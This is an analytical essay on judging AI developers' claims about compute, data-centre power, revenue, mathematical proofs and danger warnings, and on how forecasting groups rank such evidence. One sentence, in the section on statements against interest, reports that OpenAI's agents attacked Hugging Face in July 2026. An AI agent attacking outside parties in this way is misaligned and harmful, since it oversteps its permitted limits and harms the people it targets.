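A model from December 2024 is far behind the frontier now, but DeepSeek-V3 is still a good example because its Chinese developer published everything the check needs. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion of them for each token, so only those 37 billion count. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The first method gives

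6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek reported using 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800 for this stage of training. The H800 is based on the H100, and this estimate assumes that the two chips do arithmetic equally fast. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains its data on AI data centres, gives the H100's peak speed as about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for 8-bit numbers, and the peak for the more precise 16-bit numbers is half that. At full 16-bit speed, the chips could have done 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in the reported time. DeepSeek's implied utilization is therefore 3.3/9.5, or about 35%, which is within the normal range.

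The check would have caught some mistakes. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than six times what the chips could have done at full 16-bit speed. A claim by DeepSeek of fewer than about 460,000 chip-hours would have been physically impossible even with the chips running at their peak 8-bit speed.

This check could miss some false figures, though. DeepSeek did part of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, and its utilization was only 17% of the higher 8-bit peak. If the company had secretly used twice as many tokens in the same hours, utilization would have been 35% of that peak, which would not look strange either. Anyone can count the parameters, since DeepSeek released the model, but the token count and the hours are self-reported. The hours are plausible to within a factor of about two.

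Far more people misread DeepSeek's cost figure than its chip-hours. The widely quoted $5.6 million is the 2.788 million chip-hours used for all stages of training, multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that this excluded earlier research and test runs. It also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the 2,048-chip cluster. The figure is therefore not comparable to an American company's yearly spending, which covers the entire business rather than one successful training run.

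### Models whose developers disclose nothing

When a developer publishes neither set of figures, Epoch sometimes estimates training compute from press reports about the chips and the training time. It can also estimate it from benchmark scores. It uses models whose training compute is known to fit a curve showing how scores rise with compute, then reads off how much compute would usually produce the new model's scores.

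That second approach is circular if the forecaster then uses the estimate to explain the scores. An inflated benchmark score would also inflate the compute estimate, so the two would appear to confirm each other. Epoch advises leaving such estimates out of any analysis of how compute affects benchmark scores.

Each estimate in the database has a label for how far off it could be. The range each label gives is meant to contain the true value 90% of the time.

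| Label | Range around the estimate | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times lower to 3 times higher | The developer gives the details, or only utilization is a guess |
| Likely | 10 times lower to 10 times higher | An important detail is ambiguous |
| Speculative | 31 times lower to 31 times higher | Chips and training time are both guesses, as with GPT-4 |

There seems to be no public estimate at all for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. Without parameter, token or chip counts, neither formula has any inputs. Reading compute off benchmark scores requires similar recent models with known compute, which are scarce when the leading companies all keep quiet. Reinforcement learning probably makes things worse. The formula with the six covers one kind of training, on a fixed body of text, while a model that learns by trial and error also has to generate its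 own attempts. (DeepSeek-V3 spent only 0.2% of its chip-hours on everything after the main training and a stage for longer texts, so this hardly mattered in its case.)

When a company doesn't disclose the size of a training run, a forecaster should widen the range of their estimate but usually not shift its centre, because the company might be hiding an unusually large run from competitors or an unusually small one from investors.

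Widening the range can make it much less certain that a new model took more compute than its predecessor. Suppose the predecessor's compute is known, and a forecaster's best guess is that the new model took ten times as much. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the probability that the new model took more compute is over 99.9% with a "Confident" estimate and about 86% with a "Speculative" one.

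Estimates of a whole company's computing power also depend on what the company discloses. OpenAI disclosed the total power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converts to the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s. Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between its AI lab, cloud customers and other products, so Epoch's estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million.

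### Colossus 2 as announced and as built

On 17 January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2, his company xAI's new data centre in Memphis, was operational. He called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and promised an upgrade to 1.5 gigawatts in April. Teslarati's *Elon Musk's xAI brings 1GW Colossus 2 AI training cluster online* repeated the one-gigawatt figure as fact. 3DTested instead reported that Epoch had found, using satellite images, that the site had only 350 megawatts of cooling.

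Cooling is a useful clue to a site's power use because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the site has to remove. Epoch counts the cooling units in satellite images, measures their fans and estimates how much heat they could remove. For a Google site in Omaha, this gave 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. The estimate can be badly wrong if Epoch mistakes one type of cooling for another, as it did with a Microsoft building in Wisconsin that it first estimated at an unrealistic 1.5 GW. Epoch thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

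The table compares Musk's figures with the later reconstruction in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment.

| Date | Musk's announcement | Epoch's IT power | Equivalent number of H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 1,000 MW | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| April 2026 | 1,500 MW | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| June 2026 | | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| February 2027 (projected) | | 1,531 MW | 1,824,000 |

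Musk's January figure was more than four times Epoch's. He may have meant power for the whole facility, including cooling, but Epoch usually estimates that for a site like this by multiplying IT power by 1.4, which gives only 335 MW. The same calculation gives about 1,320 MW by June. The site therefore did reach a gigawatt, but up to five months after Musk's claim, and the upgrade promised for April now looks about ten months late.

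The best evidence against the January announcement is the company's own share prospectus. In it, SpaceX, whose AI arm now owns the site, describes a first cluster with about 210 MW of "compute power", followed by another 220 MW and then more than 400 MW. Epoch's three figures for 2026 appear to be running totals of these numbers, multiplied by its standard 1.14 for other computing equipment, so their close match with the prospectus isn't independent confirmation. Epoch does add dates, which it gets from the images, and a separate cooling estimate of about 850 MW for June.

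The claim to be "first in the world" was also doubtful. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana already had the computing power of about 470,000 H100s in December 2025. The ranking now depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put New Carlisle first in November with 1,037 MW, but in the same month Epoch AI's *Our latest work* called Colossus 2 the world's largest AI data centre by computing capacity.

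Forecasters can also use the chips installed at a site to estimate a rough upper limit on a model's training compute when the developer keeps it secret. If every chip at Colossus 2 in June had worked on one model for 90 days, at 35% of its 16-bit peak, the run would have used about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 900 times as much as DeepSeek-V3. Using 8-bit arithmetic might double that. The true figure for any model trained there is probably much lower, because Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also use the site, and some of its chips may be serving customers. A forecaster who attributes all of Colossus 2 to xAI's own model, Grok, will overestimate Grok's training compute.

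Physical evidence has gaps as well. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. A company could have many more chips at sites that nobody has found.

### Money planned, committed and spent

Spending figures also need to be separated into what exists and what a company has announced. After OpenAI's $1.4 trillion plan of October 2025, press reports put its planned spending on computing through 2030 at about $600 billion, then $750 billion and then $856 billion. The totals may cover different periods and kinds of spending, but all of them are plans, and revising them did not change the number of chips installed. A forecaster who raised an estimate of OpenAI's future compute by 43% because the reported plan rose from $600 billion to $856 billion would be treating planned spending as delivered computing capacity.

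OpenAI's shorter-term spending forecasts have been unreliable. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), a Turkish summary of American press reports, cites an estimate from The Information that OpenAI will burn $45 billion in cash this year, about 80% more than the company expected in February. OpenAI had also raised only $11 billion of the $20 billion it sought in its latest funding round. If its forecasts can be that far off over ten months, its plans for 2030 should be read with a very wide margin of error.

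Signed contracts are better evidence, but even they don't give one clear number. Four accounts of the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 reached four different totals for its commitments:

- $441 billion in Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*;
- more than $500 billion with six partners in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*;
- about $637 billion in named computing contracts in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*;
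- roughly $800 billion in Mowshowitz's reading.

The differences probably come from which contracts each writer included and whether they counted maximum amounts. Some contracts are for "up to" a certain sum, while many others require Anthropic to pay whether or not it uses the computing power.

Actual spending is far smaller. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $637 billion would last about 16 years, but Epoch also found that this spending was growing fourfold a year, which would use it up much sooner. The $10 billion is the better starting point for forecasting what Anthropic can train next spring.

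Forecasters should also avoid counting the same money twice. Daily Sabah reports that Google has committed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, and that Anthropic has committed about $114.5 billion to Google as a customer. Part of Google's investment may come back to it as payment for computing, so the investment and the contract are closer to one sign of confidence in AI than to two separate ones.

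### Which revenue figures to trust

As a starting point, audited accounts deserve the most trust, then the figures companies announce themselves, and then reports from unnamed sources. Anthropic's accounts became public on 26 October 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives revenue of $386 million for 2024, $4.59 billion for 2025 and $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026. (Auditors normally check only the full years in such a filing, but the company is legally liable for the rest too.)

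OpenAI has not published accounts, because its June filing for a share listing was confidential, and by early December it had not set a date for the listing, according to NTV. Its audited statement for 2025 leaked, and the Financial Times verified it. The statement showed revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors, which sensibly treats these numbers as "reported, not filed".

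Readers can misjudge a company's finances even from its official accounts. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was a paper charge. Investors held notes that convert into shares, the notes became more valuable as Anthropic's valuation rose, and accounting rules count the notes' gain in value as a loss. Anthropic's operating loss, which excludes that charge, was $693 million.

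The figures companies announce are usually *run rates*, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The term has no standard definition, as Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* points out, and Anthropic left the run-rate figure blank in its October filing. In late May 2026 the company announced a run rate of $47 billion. Its revenue for April to June was $11.56 billion, or $46.2 billion annualized. May is the middle month of that quarter, so the announced figure was about right.

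A run rate can be accurate and still mislead someone who reads it as a year's revenue. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 as $9 billion, about twice what the company earned that year, because revenue was much higher at the end of the year than at the start.

Reports about Anthropic from unnamed sources were fairly accurate. According to Epoch AI, The Information reported in December 2025 that the company projected revenue of $4.5 billion for the year, 2% below the final figure. A later report said it expected $10.9 billion for the second quarter of 2026, which was 6% too low. Anthropic's IPO filing also confirmed a series of Reuters exclusives, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

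Reports from unnamed sources did worse on OpenAI. In late September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. In December, the Wall Street Journal, also citing unnamed sources, put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion and reported that it had hardly changed in two months. A forecaster can check both reports against the third-quarter revenue that OpenAI gave investors. *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026) puts that revenue at $10 billion, up about 50% from the second quarter.

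The second quarter must then have averaged about $2.2 billion a month. A run rate of $70 billion means $5.8 billion a month. If OpenAI earned that in September, it earned only $2.1 billion each in July and August. Revenue would have had to fall slightly in the summer and then almost triple in a month. A run rate of $50 billion means $4.2 billion in September and $2.9 billion each in July and August, which is much more believable. Either Axios's sources were wrong or they counted something else, such as signed contracts that hadn't yet brought in revenue.

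The ranking is only a default, because an unnamed source who passes on a revenue figure for a completed quarter may be more useful than an executive who announces a run rate without defining it.

Revenue is also hard to compare between companies because developers can count sales made through cloud companies in two ways. They can report everything the customer pays (gross) or only what they keep after the cloud company's share (net). Futurum Group argues that Anthropic's approach makes its revenue look larger than that of companies that report net. The difference probably doesn't change which company is ahead, because Anthropic reported about $17 billion for the third quarter, and that figure would have to shrink by 41% to match OpenAI's $10 billion.

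### What revenue is evidence of

Revenue is good evidence that people find AI useful, because customers lose money if they pay for something that doesn't work. Repeat purchases are better evidence than first ones, since many companies will try a new tool once. Kahawatungu reports from Anthropic's filing that the number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026. The filing also gives a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much, an increase that curiosity alone is unlikely to explain.

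Revenue is much weaker evidence of what AI can do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but its revenue was flat that autumn. According to NTV, The Wall Street Journal attributed this largely to weaker interest in GPT-6.2 than OpenAI had expected. Customers may have preferred a rival or found the older model good enough, so the flat revenue doesn't show that OpenAI's technology had stopped improving.

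Price changes also make revenue a less reliable measure of AI progress. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI priced its model GPT-6.1 Terra 50% below two of its other models. If customers who switch to a model at half the price use it 50% more, OpenAI's revenue from them falls by a quarter even though they are getting more work out of AI. Revenue also lags behind a company's best systems because unreleased models earn nothing from customers.

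High revenue doesn't show that AI can replace the people who use it. In November Epoch AI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and four other models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees, including the two models that lead its index of general capability. Anthropic was earning more than $5 billion a month at about that time. A tool can be worth a great deal to an engineer who checks its work and still be unable to do the engineer's job, so forecasters who predict a date for AGI by extrapolating revenue need a further argument connecting revenue to AGI.

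In a forecast of automated AI research, revenue may matter mainly because it can buy computing power. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter, so customers were paying for nearly all of its computing. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue. Its plans for more computing power therefore depend much more on investors, and a forecaster should consider OpenAI less likely to carry them out in full if the next funding round also falls short.

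## What makes a developer's claim more credible

A revenue figure in a share prospectus deserves more trust than one in a press release because lawyers and auditors check it first and the company is liable if it is false. Some claims about AI progress have similar safeguards, which make false claims less likely to be published and so make the published ones stronger evidence. People also tend to believe a company that speaks against its own interest, though it can be hard to tell whether it is doing so.

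### System cards and interviews

After checking Amodei's prediction about AI-written code, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in a post for Redwood Research that he wouldn't put much trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks, even on simple factual questions. But he believes what Anthropic writes in its system cards, as long as the claim is specific and not speculative, because "there are more mechanisms that prevent falsehoods". He doesn't list them, but some are easy to guess. Staff who know the real figure can object to a draft, whereas an executive on stage has a few seconds to answer and nobody to correct him. The company also risks embarrassment if it publishes a clearly defined figure that is later shown to be wrong.

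Insiders' claims still need those checks. Greenblatt mentions an Anthropic employee who claimed at a conference that AI wrote 90% of the company's code, which he now considers plainly false. Quick answers from a press office can be unreliable too. When Forlini asked why OpenAI had taken down the launch post for GPT-6 Astra, the company first blamed a bug in its content management system, then an internet outage, and finally said it couldn't disclose the reason.

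Greenblatt suggests that if Anthropic thinks its share of AI-written code matters, it should publish the number in a system card and explain how it was measured. Forecasters can check whether developers do the same for other figures. They have reason to give less weight to a number that executives repeat in interviews for months but the company never puts in a technical document.

A system card makes a developer's figure more credible only if it explains how the figure was produced. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a planning tool on SWE-bench Verified and scored it on 489 of the 500 problems. For Claude 4, it removed the tool and used all 500. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, but readers can see why and allow for the differences. They can't do that for Astra's hallucination rate, because the system card had "barely any details about the evaluation", as the Stanford researchers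 Reuel and Hardy told Forlini. A forecaster should give a figure without such details about as much weight in a system card as in a blog post.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", which are questions the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. SoylentNews recounts that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website tracking these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. Weil deleted the post, and the researchers who had repeated the claim admitted the mistake.

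In 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to another Erdős problem, about 80 years old, and this time the response was favorable. The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called it a "spectacular solution", according to The Washington Post (2026), and Bloom wrote warmly about what AI was adding to mathematics. OpenAI had much the same incentives both times, but in 2026 it had a new proof that experts could examine.

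A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in the programming language Lean, so an expert doesn't have to. Barring a bug in Lean itself, a false theorem won't pass, so it hardly matters who submitted the proof or how much money they stood to make.

Official grading also makes a claim more credible. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The contest's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's answers. Nobody has shown either score to be wrong, but readers of OpenAI's announcement had to trust its choice of graders.

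OpenAI's own judgement of a proof is less reliable. On 14 February 2026 it posted an unreleased model's attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research problems that mathematicians had designed to test AI. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published six days later, rates five of the attempts as having a high chance of being correct. It also reports that a sixth, which OpenAI had thought likely correct, now looks wrong.

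### The 722 manuscripts

The largest test so far began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. OpenAI said in its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that it was providing Lean versions of "many of the proofs". By late November, Lean versions covered about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

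OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that a sign error in one had also ruined two others that depended on it. OpenAI revised another 14. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the true error rate may be much higher because experts have read only some of the manuscripts closely.

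Mathematicians disagree about the collection. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the proofs without a Lean version. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant and only one had a Lean proof. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI slop, while Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era.

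A forecaster can use the claim before all of this is settled. If the 42% applies to the 372 families, about 156 have a Lean proof and 216 don't. Even if half of those 216 turned out to be wrong, 264 families would remain. OpenAI does have an interest in the claim. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) points out that research-level mathematics supports the idea that AGI is near, which would help before a share listing. But that interest can't have produced the 156 Lean proofs, so it is a better reason to doubt OpenAI's description of the proofs than the proofs themselves.

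### What a Lean proof leaves open

A Lean proof can be correct even when the written proof it accompanies is wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked Astra to translate into Lean a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but Astra used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result.

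They found the same kind of mismatch in a more famous proof. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution to one of seven problems that carry a million-dollar prize, with both a written proof and a Lean version. In one step, the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version needs five, so the written claim is stronger than the one the computer checked. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. One valid proof is enough for someone forecasting what AI can do, but the mismatch matters more to mathematicians who want to learn from the written proof.

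Lean also can't check whether a company has described its theorem fairly. On 26 October OpenAI said it had proved that Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces, exists in a mathematically rigorous sense. That is half of another prize problem. A committee of five physicists checked that the Lean statement matched the problem and accepted the result on 10 November, although they said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof (Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*).

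OpenAI had also said that the work covered a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of known particles. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the construction has nothing to do with the Standard Model because it lacks a Higgs field, an essential part of that theory. He also rejects the claim about half of the prize problem. Running Lean again won't settle this second dispute, which is about whether the formal statement matches what the prize requires.

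Lean also can't check whether a result is new. In August OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs and wrote that there had been no progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. OpenAI later softened the wording in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. This mistake was milder than the Erdős one because the proofs were new, but OpenAI had again misjudged what others had already done.

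Finally, a list of valid proofs leaves out the failures. Willison (2026) read OpenAI's August post as putting the cost of each solution below $2,000, and noted that the post didn't say on how many problems the model had spent that much and failed. If the model solved one in ten, the cost per solution would be nearer $20,000. For the October release, OpenAI did give a total of roughly 4,000 attempted problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each family answers one problem, the published results cover about 9% of the problems attempted. The success rate could be higher, because OpenAI published only results it considered significant, or lower if many proofs fail. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model couldn't solve, which would show what kinds of mathematics are still too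 hard for it.

### Penalties for false statements

When a company's claim about AI progress comes without proof, as most do, a forecaster can ask what the company would lose if the claim were false.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not misstate whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

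"Catastrophic" here means a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The law therefore covers a false claim that a model can't help build a biological weapon, but probably not an inflated coding score. The penalty is also small compared with revenue, since Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Even if detection is certain, the penalty alone won't deter a company that gains more from exaggerating than it would pay, though a public finding that it had lied about safety might.

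The European Union's AI Act allows larger fines. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for reasons that include giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. But this provision covers what a company tells the regulator, so it adds little direct credibility to claims in a keynote speech or a launch post.

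US securities law covers a wider range of claims. Investors can sue a company over a materially false statement in the registration statement for its shares, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Predictions and other forward-looking statements usually get more protection. Since 1995 a safe harbour has shielded many of them from private lawsuits, for example when the company adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. It applies only to companies that already file public reports, and it excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering.

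A prediction in Anthropic's October prospectus therefore carried more legal risk than the same prediction would in a later earnings call. OpenAI can't use the safe harbour for its offering either. Other things being equal, a forecaster should trust a specific prediction in a prospectus more than one the company makes after its shares start trading.

The law still allows companies a lot of optimism. Courts tend to treat vague praise as something no reasonable investor would rely on, and a sincere opinion doesn't count as false just because it turns out to be wrong. Greg Brockman's remark that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI would be hard to sue over for both reasons. The law also gives companies good reason to list every danger their lawyers can think of, because they can be held liable for leaving a risk out of a prospectus but hardly ever for including an unnecessary one.

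### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Penalties don't deter false statements much unless somebody can detect them. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access to its systems. These arrangements could help most with claims that nobody outside can test, such as productivity figures. But a pledge to admit evaluators is a plan, and it makes a company's figures more credible only once the evaluators have seen the underlying data and can publish what they find.

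METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its November study, so its estimate of the company's pace is much stronger evidence than Anthropic's own estimate would have been. But Anthropic could still redact part of the analysis, so a forecaster should check who had the final say over publication as well as how much the evaluators saw.

It also matters who picks the evaluators. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel that OpenAI set up and describes as independent, advised AI companies not to give chosen individuals early access to results. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that the group warned of unequal access, biased selection and borrowed reputation, in which a famous reviewer's name makes a claim look sound before the review has happened.

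OpenAI convened the Yang–Mills committee and announced the result weeks before outsiders could read the proof. The committee's members are eminent physicists, and nothing suggests that they did their work badly. But for about a month, Woit and other critics had no way to challenge OpenAI's description of the result. Until a company-picked reviewer has reported, a forecaster should treat the claim as if there were no reviewer. Afterwards, the forecaster should count only what the reviewer checked, which in this case was mainly that the Lean statement matched the claim.

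### Statements against interest

People usually believe a company's admissions because it has little reason to invent them. But an admission is good evidence of the company's honesty only if the company could have kept the matter secret. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had its own evidence, so OpenAI couldn't have counted on keeping the attack secret. OpenAI's disclosure is good evidence that the attack happened, but weak evidence that OpenAI would report an incident nobody else had noticed.

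The three withdrawn manuscripts are harder to judge because accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts. If OpenAI found the error, it was checking its own work and reporting mistakes, which makes the remaining manuscripts somewhat more credible, but if outsiders found it, OpenAI had little choice but to withdraw the three.

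A finding of slow progress can also serve a company's interests. Anthropic, for example, concluded that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in its pace of progress, which kept the company below its own danger threshold. Admitting something minor can also make a company look honest while doing it little harm. OpenAI lost very little by conceding that one of its ten First Proof attempts was wrong, although it deserves some credit for doing so within a week.

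Actions that cost money are harder to fake than statements. When OpenAI paused training for two weeks and restricted its work on Astra, it gave up time on expensive chips. Shelving a finished model can cost a company months of sales, but only if customers would have bought it. A company with a disappointing model might prefer to say it was too dangerous to release. Test results from before the decision would help rule that out.

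### Warnings that a model is dangerous

A company's statement that its new model could help people carry out serious cyberattacks can be read as an admission or as an advertisement. On the first reading, the company would say this only if its test results required it, because the statement may frighten customers and bring regulation. On the second, the company is promoting the model, because a model that can break into computer systems must be very capable, and investors and security teams will want to hear about it. OpenAI sells a cybersecurity model, so some of its customers want to buy nearly the same capability that such a warning describes.

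Both can be true at once. Still, they lead to different expectations about what else the company will do.

| What to look at | If the warning is mainly an admission | If it is mainly an advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | The company withholds the dangerous abilities even from customers who would pay | Sales continue much as before |
| Evidence | It publishes specific tests, including ones the model failed | It offers general claims and striking anecdotes |
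| Later models | It also reports when a model is less dangerous than expected | Every model is the most dangerous yet |
| Regulation | It supports rules that would restrict its own work soon | It supports rules that are distant or mostly burden rivals |

None of these signs is decisive. Limited access can create a sense of exclusivity, for example, and a company may support strict rules because it expects to comply more easily than smaller rivals. But a costly restriction is usually stronger evidence than the warning itself. Suppose a company would issue a warning with probability 0.8 if its model were dangerous and 0.5 if it were not. The warning would raise a 20% belief that the model is dangerous to 29%. If the company would also withhold the model from paying customers with probability 0.5 if it were dangerous and 0.05 if it were not, withholding it would alone raise the 20% to 71%.

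The evidence on Astra is mixed, but on balance it suggests a real concern. OpenAI's restrictions disrupted its own research, and it published Astra's perfect score on older software flaws alongside a much lower score on new ones. But OpenAI also had a product to promote and a share listing to prepare for. The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are weaker evidence, since any company selling shares has a legal reason to list its risks.

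A forecaster can often avoid choosing between the two interpretations by separating the warning into two claims. "The model is very good at hacking" is a capability claim that the company may profit from, so it needs as much support as any other boast. "We can't reliably control it" is much harder to use in an advertisement. If a company says both, the second claim deserves more trust, but it doesn't show that the model is more capable than the tests suggest.

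## How forecasting groups rank their evidence

Groups that track AI progress can't judge every company claim from scratch, so they have rules about which evidence to accept. These rules vary widely. One group calls a score verified only if it ran the test itself, another combines its own results with companies' results in a single index, and a well-known forecasting site lets a developer's statement settle a question about general AI.

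### Epoch AI's three lists

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index turns scores on 59 benchmarks into one number for each of 264 models. Epoch AI lists the benchmarks by where their scores come from:

- It runs 13 itself, including GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath.
- It takes 32 from outside leaderboards, such as ARC-AGI-2 and METR's time horizons.
- For the other 14, it uses scores that developers reported.

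Most of the 14 are older tests, which Epoch AI added to cover a wider range of difficulty. It concedes that companies may have cherry-picked these scores, and it relies on the other two lists to limit the effect, because the people who run those tests publish all results, good or bad. Today's best models get nearly everything right on most of the older tests, so self-reports probably affect the index scores of 2023 models much more than that of GPT-6 Astra.

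The lists show who reported a score, but not always who had an interest in it. For example, GDPval is on the list of outside leaderboards, even though OpenAI created it.

Epoch AI usually publishes logs of the models' answers for the tests it runs itself, and it links every outside score to its source. It runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. In 2024 it measured 55% on that test, give or take 3 points, for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Anthropic had claimed 65%. Epoch attributed the gap to different test settings but couldn't tell which ones, because companies often don't publish them. The gaps it later found for newer models on the same test were much smaller.

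### What ARC Prize will verify

ARC Prize created its "Verified" label because companies were announcing scores from different tasks and prompts, which nobody could compare. A model can earn the label only on hidden tasks, through ARC Prize's own verification process. The current testing policy of ARC Prize has several other safeguards:

- Companies must agree not to keep any of the tasks that pass through their servers.
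- Models get no web search or other extra tools by default.
- Staff and board members with a personal interest in a company, such as shares or a job offer, take no part in decisions about testing its models.
- Results come out within 30 days of a model's public release, and sponsors can't delay them.

Some of ARC Prize's donors are AI companies, but the policy gives donors no access to the hidden tasks. Three academics review the methods but not individual results.

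The policy has weaknesses. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so luck can affect the scores. It also caps spending at $10,000 a run, but every Astra run it published for ARC-AGI-3 cost more, from $17,332 to $49,791. Comparing Astra's scores with other models' scores would be unfair if ARC Prize held those models to the cap, though the extra spending doesn't make Astra's scores wrong.

ARC Prize calls this set of tasks "semi-private" because sending tasks to a company's servers always carries some risk of a leak. It does not test frontier models on its most secure tasks, which it reserves for its yearly competition. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that 1,455 teams entered the last competition and that the best reached 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

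ARC Prize lists self-reported scores separately, on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Three entries from July 2026, weeks before Astra's launch, have claimed scores of 99% or more on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's own entry, which it describes as "Maximum human intelligence built into an agent harness", scored 95.3%. Anyone can study the public games and build what they learn into a harness, so a high score on them may reflect the builder's ability more than the model's.

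ARC Prize sometimes verifies an outstanding outside entry. When it does, it checks that the entry's public and hidden scores are within 3 points of each other on ARC-AGI-2, or 15 points on ARC-AGI-3. The 15-point limit would miss large gaps between low scores, since an entry that scored 14% on the public games and zero on the hidden ones would pass.

### Whose word settles a question

A forecasting site also has to decide who declares that an event has happened. In Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, a demonstration can settle the question, and so can a "confident credible statement by its developers" that an existing system meets the listed criteria. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it.

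Greg Brockman's remark that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI wouldn't count, because he didn't refer to the question's criteria. A system card that addressed each one might count. Forecasters are therefore partly predicting what a company will announce.

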